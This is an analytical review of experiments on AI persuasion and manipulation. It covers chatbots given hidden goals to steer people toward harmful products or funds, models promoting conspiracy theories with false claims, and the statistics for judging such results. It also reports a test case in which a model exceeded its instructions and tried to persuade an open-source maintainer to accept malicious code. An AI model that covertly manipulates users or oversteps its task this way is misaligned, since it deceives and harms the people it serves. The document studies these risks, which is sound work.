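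OpenAI can describe only the influence operations it catches, and one that blended in with ordinary users would be harder to catch. Its reports may therefore overrepresent failures, unlike journals, which tend to favor successes. OpenAI also began these reports in 2024, when its models were much weaker. Still, an operation that changed many minds would probably leave traces outside OpenAI's records, and Tadepalli's examples suggest that good AI writing doesn't give an anonymous account an audience.

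Those who expect larger effects in future can reply that people will use AI more often, trust it more, and have access to better models. Repeated use matters only if the effects accumulate. Suppose each eight-week period adds 0.034 standard deviations and a share r of the accumulated effect survives into the next period. Over a long time, the total approaches

$$\frac{0.034}{1-r}$$

If a third survives, that is about 0.05, hardly more than the effect of the first eight weeks. If nothing faded, the total would reach 0.22 after a year. Studies of single conversations suggest that most of the effect fades, but nobody knows whether this also happens when people encounter the same argument every few weeks.

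The evidence on trust is mixed. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having fixed opinions, so there seemed little point in trying to change those opinions.

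Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration. People may care more about immigration than about when to exercise, and argue back whoever they think they are talking to. In the covert experiment, the open conversation came after people had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 9 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, close to the 9.4-point average in the British experiments, where people had never used the chatbot before. Two months of use therefore doesn't seem to have made people much easier to persuade, though the studies differ in country, policy and model.

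As for better models, the same Chinese commentary reports that Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who has studied AI persuasion since 2022, thinks human persuadability is already closer to its ceiling than its floor. Brendan Nyhan, another researcher it cites, notes that each new communication technology has set off similar fears, many of them exaggerated. Past false alarms are only a loose guide to a technology that can hold a separate conversation with every user. But a better model doesn't by itself get more people to talk to it. If 1% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, doubling its effect on them helps the campaign no more than getting another 1% to use it.

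Reach is much less of a problem for the company behind a popular assistant, which already has an audience. Chen and colleagues put the combined daily users of six leading chatbots at 121 million in March 2025. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no detectable effect from models that weren't instructed to take a side, so an unintended political slant may not matter much. Deliberate covert persuasion could matter more. An effect of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would be a million people. A company pushing everyone in the same direction would get less than that, because many users would already agree with it, whereas Kalla and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed.

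Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. This is convincing for campaigns, which must pay for every conversation, but less certain for an assistant that people consult about all sorts of things. A particular economic policy may rarely come up in two months of ordinary use, but many users might ask about the candidates in the week before an election.

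## Judging the evidence on AI manipulation

A persuasion experiment has to measure how far opinions or choices moved. An experiment on manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, must also establish how the AI moved people and whether they ended up worse off. The method and the result don't always match, since a chatbot might use guilt to get a smoker to quit, or sell someone an unsuitable insurance policy using only true statements.

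*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) counts how often a model uses manipulative tactics and separately measures how far people's beliefs and actions change. A model may guilt-trip people in every reply without changing anyone's mind, or do so rarely and still be very effective. Developers can count tactics before they release a model, so the counts would be a convenient warning sign if they predicted harm.

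### A small trial with large effects

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful fitness tracker, for example, looked cheap but needed a subscription that eventually put it over the buyer's budget.

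Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

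The main outcome was the share of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues tested the differences as if all 699 decisions were independent, but each person made three. If the decisions of one person have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

$$SE_{\text{corrected}} = SE \times \sqrt{1 + (3-1)\rho}$$

The last two columns of the table show the 95% intervals with no correlation (ρ = 0) and with a perfect one (ρ = 1):

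| Decisions and AI version | Harmful switches | With the neutral AI | Difference (pp) | Interval, ρ = 0 | Interval, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, manipulative | 61.4% | 28.3% | 33.1 | 21.0 to 45.1 | 12.2 to 53.9 |
| Financial, with tactics | 59.6% | 28.3% | 31.3 | 19.2 to 43.4 | 10.4 to 52.3 |
| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3% | 12.8% | 29.5 | 18.5 to 40.5 | 10.5 to 48.6 |
| Emotional, with tactics | 41.5% | 12.8% | 28.6 | 18.0 to 39.2 | 10.3 to 47.0 |

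All the intervals exclude zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences, but their size is much less certain. The paper's abstract also gives different rates for the first row, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would reduce the difference to 26.5 points.

The outcome is defined oddly, because it includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, but this doesn't matter much. About 52% of financial decisions ended on a harmful option with the neutral AI and 85% with the manipulative one, which is again a gap of 33 points.

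The choice of control group matters more. Nobody made the decisions without an AI, and the neutral AI improved people's choices, so the gap between the groups combines the manipulative AI's harm with the neutral AI's help. In the emotional decisions, the neutral AI raised the average rating of the good option by 1.03 points out of ten, while the manipulative one lowered it by only 0.17. Most of that gap therefore came from the neutral AI's good advice. However, the manipulative AI raised the rating of its hidden target by 1.44 points.

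The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants answered on behalf of an imaginary user, chose among products with no brand names, and spent no money. They had little reason to resist the advice and no earlier experience of the products to compare it with.

The main result remains significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the number of comparisons is a problem for the claims about who is most vulnerable. The team estimated 54 coefficients for characteristics such as age, personality and self-esteem, and two were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three.

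The sample is also too small to show that psychological tactics add nothing. In the financial decisions, the version with tactics did 1.8 points worse than the version without them, but the interval runs from 14 points worse to 11 points better, even when all decisions are treated as independent.

An estimate this noisy needs more shrinkage than one from a large persuasion trial. Suppose the true effects of comparable manipulations have a standard deviation τ of 10 points around their average. The share of an estimate's distance from that average that shrinkage removes is

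$$\frac{SE^2}{SE^2 + \tau^2}$$

With a standard error of 8 points, in the middle of the range for this trial, the estimate should move 39% of the way toward the average of comparable studies. If that average were 20 points, the estimate of 33 would fall to about 28. With a standard error of 0.5 points, which a very large trial can reach, the estimate should move only 0.2% of the way. This adjusts only for noise. The helpful control group and the lack of real stakes are further reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice.

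### Bad advice with real money

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) solved two of these problems. Participants chose between two index funds with different fees. One fund paid more whatever the market did, so the better choice didn't depend on anyone's taste for risk. The preregistered experiment included 300 investors who decided without advice and about 300 in each group that got advice.

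Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. When a chatbot promoted the worse one, only 34.4% did, a drop of 29.3 points with an interval from about 22 to 36. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose it. Human advisers with no financial training, who earned £2.50 if they succeeded, were less effective. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% still chose the better one.

These results support Sabour and colleagues' finding that a chatbot with a hidden goal can strongly influence an unfamiliar product choice. They also show how much the measured effect depends on the control group. If Greubel and colleagues had compared the bad chatbot with the helpful one, the gap would have been 52.8 points instead of 29.3.

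People had real money at stake, but very little. Given the fees and the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund had an expected cost of at most about 9 pence, and close to nothing for those who invested about two thirds of their income. Someone choosing a pension has much more at stake, and might check the chatbot's arithmetic or ask somebody else.

### Hidden advertising and warnings

Advertising is a likely use of these methods. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 22% of participants chose a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search page, compared with 61% when a chatbot argued for those books. When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 27% chose one, so nearly all of the increase came from what the chatbot wrote.

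The experiment shows that hidden advertising can work, but a sponsored book may be just as good as the one a person would otherwise have bought. To show harm, researchers would need to compare how satisfied the buyers were, or use a product that was clearly worse.

*The Illusion of Choice* uses decisions with known right answers. Its AI drew on documents that the researchers had tampered with, and was instructed to present the evidence misleadingly. Human accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points. That figure is the worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the typical effect, just as the result from the best of twenty prompts would be.

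Warnings had mixed results. In the book experiment, some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw "Sponsored" labels throughout. According to Greubel and colleagues, these disclosures did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. The book researchers suggest that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that a bank provided the chatbot and had a financial interest in their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, this warning raised the share of investors choosing the better one by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −7 to 9. They call the chatbot's influence "undiminished", but the data are also consistent with a warning that prevented up to 30% of the damage.

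By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a notice that made a political chatbot less persuasive. The notice said that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The notice may have worked because it described what the chatbot was about to do, whereas the investors knew that somebody might profit but not which fund earned the bonus. This explanation is untested, and disclosure may simply affect opinions on policy differently from choices between funds.

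### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues tested deceit directly by allowing an AI to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Each of their 3,996 participants named a theory, rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, and talked with an AI that argued for or against it. In at least the first three experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so participants whose belief grew were usually moving away from the truth.

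The table shows the average change in belief, with 95% intervals, and the share of the AI's supporting claims that were false when it argued for the theory:

| AI | Arguing for (points) | Arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | −12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | −12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% |
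| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | −11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | −17.1 (12.8 to 21.4) | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | −25.3 (19.4 to 31.1) | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | −18.5 (14.1 to 22.9) | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the effects in the two directions are almost equal. The intervals exclude a difference much larger than 4 points, so this is a fairly precise null result. However, the sizes of individual shifts were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The false arguments in favour more often produced small shifts.

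Costello and colleagues had no control group without persuasion. They relied instead on earlier experiments in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. That is reasonable, but it doesn't remove demand effects, which could add to the belief change in both directions and make the two changes look more alike.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut how much it raised belief in conspiracies by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and barely changed its effect when it argued against them. Costello and colleagues attribute this cut largely to the AI changing sides. In about 15% of conversations, it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The other conversations must then have raised belief by about 7.8 points on average. So a little over half of the cut came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from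 the AI not complying.

The accuracy instruction was tested on a separate sample whose average age was 48 instead of 59, which weakens the comparison. But age had no reliable link to susceptibility, and the effect of arguing against the theories stayed about the same, so the instruction probably caused most of the change.

Accurate claims could still mislead, because the AI could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would miss this kind of manipulation.

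In the first experiment, a correction straight after the conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But before the correction, participants had to confirm they understood that they had probably seen false claims. Some may have lowered their ratings further because that was clearly the expected answer.

The effects of arguing for and against a theory differed most in what people were willing to post. After the newer models argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would publicly post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the models argued in favour, that proportion rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither rise was quite statistically significant. The significance level for Claude implies an interval from about zero to 18 points, so the true increase could be substantial.

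Costello and colleagues report that the effect on posts was 28 times as large when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory as when it argued for one. This ratio includes GPT-5.2, which usually argued against conspiracy theories when told to promote them, and so brought the average effect of promotion close to zero. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, the ratio was about three.

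### Whether more tactics mean more influence

Of the three models that usually complied with requests to promote conspiracies, Gemini made the largest share of false claims but raised belief the least. This suggests that false claims were not what changed minds, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. The larger DeepMind study also found no consistent link between tactics and results.

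Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investments and health supplements in the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive the other half. Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises.

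The model used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% otherwise. Both figures would be higher if they counted conversations instead of replies. If tactics were spread independently across replies, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic with the instruction and 37% without it.

On policy questions, both versions were more effective than the cards on three of the four outcomes. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, even though the manipulative one used tactics about three and a half times as often. In the investment experiments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing preferences but not at reversing them. In the health experiments, it reversed more preferences than the other version. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't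 say how far the frequency of tactics explains those differences.

The links between particular tactics and changes in belief were also mixed. Belief changed less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it attacked another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but adds that this needs more research.

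An experiment can avoid the problem by randomly assigning the tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) did this with chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. After a conversation of about 15 minutes, the participant said goodbye, and the chatbot sent either an ordinary reply or one of five manipulative ones. In one of these, the chatbot said it existed only for the participant and begged them to stay. Participants then rated feelings such as guilt, curiosity and enjoyment. This design can measure the immediate effect of a particular message, but not how receiving such messages every evening affects a lonely person.

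The DeepMind study didn't measure harm either. Causing real harm would have been unethical, so the researchers counted any change toward the model's goal instead. Such a change did not necessarily leave a person worse off, for example if they moved from a cautious fund to a riskier one. The frequency of tactics did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded, and it is unknown whether that frequency predicts harm.

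### Why imprecise estimates do not mean low risk

The largest manipulation studies now have about as many participants as some of the large persuasion trials, but they divide them among more questions. DeepMind's 10,101 people were spread over 27 combinations of country, topic and type of information, or about 370 in each. The main estimates also measure different things:

| Study | People per group | Standard error of a main estimate | What counted as a bad outcome |
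|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | about 39 | 6 to 11 pp | A harmful option in a hypothetical decision |
| Greubel and colleagues | about 300 | 3.6 pp | A fund that paid a few pence less |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | about 550 | 0.7 points | More belief in a theory that was usually false |

None of the studies in the table measured lasting harm to a real user. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims before participants left, as ethics required, so their experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, some of whom may be especially easy to exploit. The eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot tested everyday use, but only for opinions on economic policy, not for decisions about money, health or relationships.

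Averages can also miss rare but severe harm. If a study of n people finds no cases of serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For a study of 1,000 people, that is 0.3%. Among 100 million users of a chatbot that behaved the same way, that rate would mean 300,000 people seriously harmed.

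## Working out an expected real-world effect from a headline result

A headline result, such as a 13-point shift in opinion after one conversation, describes people in a study on the day they took part. A campaign or a regulator usually wants to know how much a whole population will change by some later date. Getting from one figure to the other takes five steps:

1. State the quantity wanted: whose opinion or action, when, and compared with what.
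2. Shrink the result to allow for noise and selection.
3. Adjust for fading.
4. Adjust for exposure.
5. Check the answer against a direct field result, if there is one.

The arithmetic is easy. Choosing the inputs is harder, because nobody has measured some of them.

### Stating the quantity

Estimating AI's persuasive effect requires a specific question, such as how much average support for a policy would change among all adults in a region, ten months from now, if a campaign that would otherwise contact nobody used a chatbot. Changing any part of this question changes the inputs. For example, if the chatbot replaces human persuaders, the calculation starts from AI's lead over them after ten months, 1.5 points, instead of 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that we don't yet know how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion, or for whom.

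The outcome a study measures matters as much as the comparison it makes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that effects on attitudes poorly predicted effects on signing petitions, so a forecast of signatures should start from a study that counted signatures.

If a headline result only measures how persuasive raters found the messages, no correction can turn it into an effect size, because such ratings rarely correlate with how far messages change opinions. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on these ratings when it classed political persuasion by its o1 model as a medium risk.

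### Shrinking a noisy result

Shrinkage combines a study's result with a prior, which is a description of the effects we would expect before seeing the study. The prior has a mean and a variance (its squared standard deviation):

$$\text{estimate} = \text{prior mean} + w \times (\text{result} - \text{prior mean}), \qquad w = \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + SE^2}$$

The weight w is the share of the variation between study results that comes from real differences in effect. The rest is noise.

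Suppose a study with 50 people per group finds d = 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and the prior has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Then

$$w = \frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.20^2} = 0.2, \qquad 0.10 + 0.2 \times (0.50 - 0.10) = 0.18$$

With 5,000 people per group, the standard error would be 0.02, w would be 0.96 and the estimate would be 0.48, so the result would barely change.

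Van Zwet and Cator (2020) explain in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that shrinkage also deals with one kind of selection, which is looking only at significant results. Raw results are right on average over many repeats of one experiment, but a reader starts from a result and has to estimate the true effect behind it. Among many studies like the small one, with true effects that follow the prior, those that find 0.50 have true effects averaging 0.18. The shrunken estimate equals the average true effect in this way for any result, so selecting the significant ones doesn't bias it.

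Selecting for significance biases raw estimates, and van Zwet and Cator prove that the exaggeration gets worse as power falls. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the median randomized trial has a power of 13%, and a significant result from such a trial overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. If the true effect is 0.18, the small study has a similar power, about 15%, and its result of 0.50 is 2.8 times too high.

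The formula assumes that the result is a single measurement with ordinary random error. If the researchers ran five analyses of the same data and reported only the largest effect, the formula corrects too little.

### Where the prior comes from

*A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) recommends taking the prior from a large collection of similar studies. A wider collection gives a prior that applies to more cases but is less informative about each one.

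The spread of the published results is too large to use as the prior's standard deviation, because it includes noise. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.22 and a typical standard error of 0.20, the true effects have a standard deviation of about √(0.22² − 0.20²), or 0.09. The mean needs correcting too, since journals may have published results selectively. With the uncorrected nudge average of 0.43 as the prior mean, the small study's 0.50 would shrink only to 0.44.

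For AI persuasion, people can reasonably disagree about which studies are similar. A sceptic might choose campaign advertisements. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites research in which these moved ratings of candidates by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.04 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 (assumed). Someone more generous might choose the large conversation experiments, where a typical effect of 9 points is about 0.36 standard deviations on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 (assumed). The table shows what each prior does to a result of d = 0.50. The priors' standard deviations are all assumed, as is the mean of the middle prior:

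| Prior | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimate if SE = 0.20 | Estimate if SE = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Generous | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For the small study, the generous estimate is about six times the sceptical one, so the answer depends mostly on the prior, which a single figure would hide. For the large study, the prior hardly matters. A precise result of 0.50 is more than eight standard deviations from what we would expect under the sceptical prior, which is a good reason to abandon that prior.

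### From 12.9 points to a tenth of a point

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are an example of large studies. The effect to estimate is how much a whole population's average opinion would differ about ten months after some of its members talk with a persuasive AI, compared with if no persuasive conversations had taken place.

The immediate effect was 12.9 points. With a standard error of 0.75 points and a prior of 9 points with a standard deviation of 4 (all assumed), it shrinks only to 12.8. After a median of ten months, 1.9 points remained. If 5% of the population has one such conversation (assumed), responds as the participants did (assumed) and doesn't influence anyone else (assumed), the population average moves by

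$$0.05 \times 1.9 \approx 0.1 \text{ points}$$

The follow-up's interval, from 0.4 to 3.3 points, gives a range of 0.02 to 0.17 points. This range reflects only sampling error, not uncertainty about the 5%.

Shrinkage matters more for the follow-up than for the headline result, because the follow-up's standard error of 0.74 is large compared with its effect of 1.9. A sceptical prior of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.5 (assumed) would lower the 1.9 to 0.9. A generous prior of 3 points with a standard deviation of 2 (assumed) would raise it to 2.0. The population average would then move by 0.05 to 0.10 points.

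Under the normal model, assuming a standard deviation of 25 and evenly split opinion, a lasting shift of 1.9 points on the opinion scale raises support by about 3 percentage points among people who had the conversation. That is 0.15% of the population, or 1,500 people per million.

### Varying reach and repetition

For a text-message campaign, 5% is probably too high. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is 0.9%, the same share of people as held a conversation after seeing the Meta advertisement with a $1 reward.

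A partner at a company that sells such texting gives higher figures. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, he says that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. So between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted have a long exchange. He also gives totals of 2.5 million messages and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 messages. This 1% rate is compatible with the higher reply rate if people get several messages each, and it is a better guide to what one message achieves. Campaign texts are also usually much shorter than the AI's replies in the experiments, which would probably make them less persuasive.

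People also go to chatbots on their own. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use one to learn about candidates. Whoever controls the chatbot could reach these voters, though this matters mainly if the chatbot has instructions to favour a candidate.

Nor is it clear how much repetition adds. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated conversations with AI, was designed to help answer this. Its authors expect repeated conversations to affect trust and certainty to varying degrees, with no uniform effect. The table therefore includes two assumptions about five conversations. In one, each conversation adds half as much as the one before. In the other, all five add the full 1.9 points. The entries are changes in the population average after about ten months:

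| Reach | One conversation | Five, with halving gains (assumed) | Five, adding in full (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (replies in Wisconsin) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 5% (assumed) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 15% (voters planning to ask a chatbot) | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| 50% (assumed) | 0.95 | 1.84 | 4.75 |

Timing can matter as much as repetition. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 39% of the effect remained after a month. Assuming the same holds here, a conversation one month before an election would have a 5-point effect on polling day, and reaching 5% of voters would move the average by 0.25 points. A campaign would therefore do better to hold its conversations close to polling day.

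### Checking the answer in the field

The nearest field result comes from the experiment by Kalla and colleagues, in which eight weeks with a covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. If the scale's standard deviation is 25 points (assumed), that is about 0.9 points. This average already includes people who never raised the topic, so it needs no adjustment for exposure.

If a forecast for that experiment had assumed that every user would encounter the covert arguments and that these would work as well as an open conversation, it would have predicted about 9 points. The top of the rough interval for the result is 3 points, so at least one of those assumptions would have to be wrong.

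A forecast of 0.1 points would pass the same check, but so would a forecast of zero. To detect a difference of 0.1 points reliably, a trial would need about a million people per group, or fewer if it adjusted for initial opinions. Field experiments of a realistic size can therefore detect a forecast that is ten times too high but can't confirm a very small one.

When a forecast and a field result are both uncertain, the shrinkage formula can combine them by treating the forecast as the prior. Suppose the forecast is 3 points with a standard deviation of 2 (both assumed), and the field result is 0.9 points with a standard error of about 1.1. The combined estimate is then roughly 1.4 points.

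### Mistakes in combining corrections

Academic nudge trials reported effects about six times as large as government ones, but dividing AI results by six is not a reliable way to estimate their real-world effect. Selective publication and differences between the nudges explain most of the nudge gap, whereas the AI effect faded within a single set of participants. Dividing the headline 12.9 points by six gives 2.1, which is close to the 1.9 that remained after ten months only by coincidence. After one month, more than a third of the effect was still there, so dividing by six would have understated it. If only 5% of a population has a conversation, dividing by six greatly overstates the average effect, which after ten months is less than a hundredth of the headline figure.

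Another mistake is to correct twice for the same cause. Dividing by 2.9 for exaggeration after shrinking 0.50 to 0.18 would do this, because shrinkage has already removed the exaggeration. Similarly, multiplying the 1.9 points by the 14% retention rate would count fading twice and give 0.3.

The overlap is harder to spot when a correction comes from expert judgement. The median expert surveyed by Chen and colleagues expected 14% of an advertisement's effect to survive in the real world. That figure presumably allows for inattentive viewers, but it may also include some fading, so combining it with a retention rate could count fading twice. The estimate is also for advertisements, not chatbots.

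Multiplying average reach by average effect is safe only if the two are unrelated. In general,

$$E[\text{reach} \times \text{effect}] = E[\text{reach}] \times E[\text{effect}] + \text{Cov}(\text{reach}, \text{effect})$$

The last term, the covariance, is negative if the people a chatbot reaches most easily are the hardest to persuade. Suppose half the population knows little about an issue and keeps 3 points of a conversation's effect, while the better informed half keeps 0.8. The average is still 1.9 points. Suppose also that the chatbot reaches 1% of the less informed half and 9% of the better informed half. Average reach is still 5%, but the average shift across the population is only 0.05 points. It would be 0.14 points if the two reach figures were swapped.

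Some evidence supports such a pattern. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. People who know little about an issue may also be less inclined to discuss it with a chatbot.

### Reasons to adjust upward

Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones in these studies, just as the models in Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark did better against advertisements than earlier models had. But doubling the lasting effect would raise the worked estimate only from 0.1 to 0.2 points. Greater reach could raise it much more. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

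Reach may well grow. CBS News reports that campaigns' AI agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, so a shortage of staff no longer limits campaigns, though they still need voters who are willing to reply. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still consume little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

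Some people are easier to influence than the average participant, and an average effect can hide them. For example, if 2% of users were five times as susceptible as everyone else, the overall effect would be only 8% higher than without them. Estimating harm to vulnerable people therefore requires separate figures for that group.

The same effect matters more in a close election. Assuming that each of the 1,500 new supporters per million voters switched from the opposing candidate, the margin would change by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. Few elections are that close, but in those that are, an effect too small for any experiment to detect could change the winner.

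### When the average is the wrong number

A campaign deciding whether to buy a chatbot can reasonably use the expected effect, but a regulator worried about a rare but serious outcome also needs the worst plausible case.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI moves average opinion by 0.1 points before an election. There is also a 1% chance that the developer of a popular assistant steers it towards one side, reaches half of all voters and leaves each of them 5 points closer to that side on polling day (all assumed). The population would then move by 2.5 points, and under the normal model support in an evenly split electorate would rise by about 4 percentage points. The expected effect is

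$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 2.5 \approx 0.12 \text{ points}$$

This is almost the same as the estimate without the rare case, although the rare case could decide the election. It is unclear how plausible the rare case is, because the eight-week experiment tested covert steering only on an economic policy.

Population averages are even less useful when the AI needs to persuade only one person. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a case from the institute's own testing in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

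If each attempt of this kind succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Assuming that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. Maintainers might warn each other after the first few attempts, which would lower the chance of success. A persuasion experiment with 1,000 people per group could easily miss a 1% success rate if a few people in the control group also accepted the code.

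## Designing an evaluation that does not inflate its result

Forecasting AI's real-world effect requires many assumptions because few studies measure lasting effects, actions or natural exposure. Someone who commissions a new study can ask for these measurements from the start. Most decisions that prevent inflated results are made before data collection begins, and a reviewer can check many of them against the study's public plan.

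### What to measure and what to compare it with

A study should have one main outcome, chosen in advance, and report it as the headline result. If a team tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the AI affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks significant. The team can still report the other outcomes as secondary results.

The right comparison depends on the decision the study will inform. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study that compared a chatbot with flashcards listing common arguments about the topic. This comparison measures what a conversation adds to ordinary written material. Measuring how far the chatbot moves people who would otherwise have read nothing would require a third group that sees nothing about the topic.

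The team also needs to decide on the smallest effect that matters, because a null result is hard to interpret without that threshold. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 1 point raises support from 50% to about 51.6% under the normal model. An election regulator might care about that, but a charity choosing between two fundraising scripts might not.

The team then preregisters all of this, along with the sample size, exclusion rules and analysis. A reviewer should worry if the registration is dated after data collection began, or if the paper's main outcome differs from the one in the plan.

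A registered report goes further. Before the team collects data, a journal's referees review the question and methods, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the team follows the plan. The journal therefore can't favor significant results, and referees can ask for a larger sample while the team can still recruit one.

But review can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The plan can instead give a rule for choosing the model, such as testing whichever one a company offers to most users on the start date. Internal company evaluations don't go through a journal, but an outside body could approve the plan and promise to publish the result.

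### How many people the study needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a standardized effect d at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \times (1 - r^2)$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The correlation between people's answers before and after the treatment is r, which is set to 0 if the study has no pre-test. An effect of 1 point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 is d = 0.04, so the study needs about 9,800 people per group without a pre-test, or about 3,500 with one that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome.

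A pre-test helps because most of the variation in final answers comes from opinions people already had, which the analysis can adjust for. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the regression explained 94% of the variation in final preferences. When opinions are that stable, about 590 people per group would be enough, compared with about 7,400 per group if the correlation between pre-test and final answers were 0.5.

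This table shows the smallest effect, in points, that a study has an 80% chance of detecting on the same scale:

| People per group | Without a pre-test | With a pre-test (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
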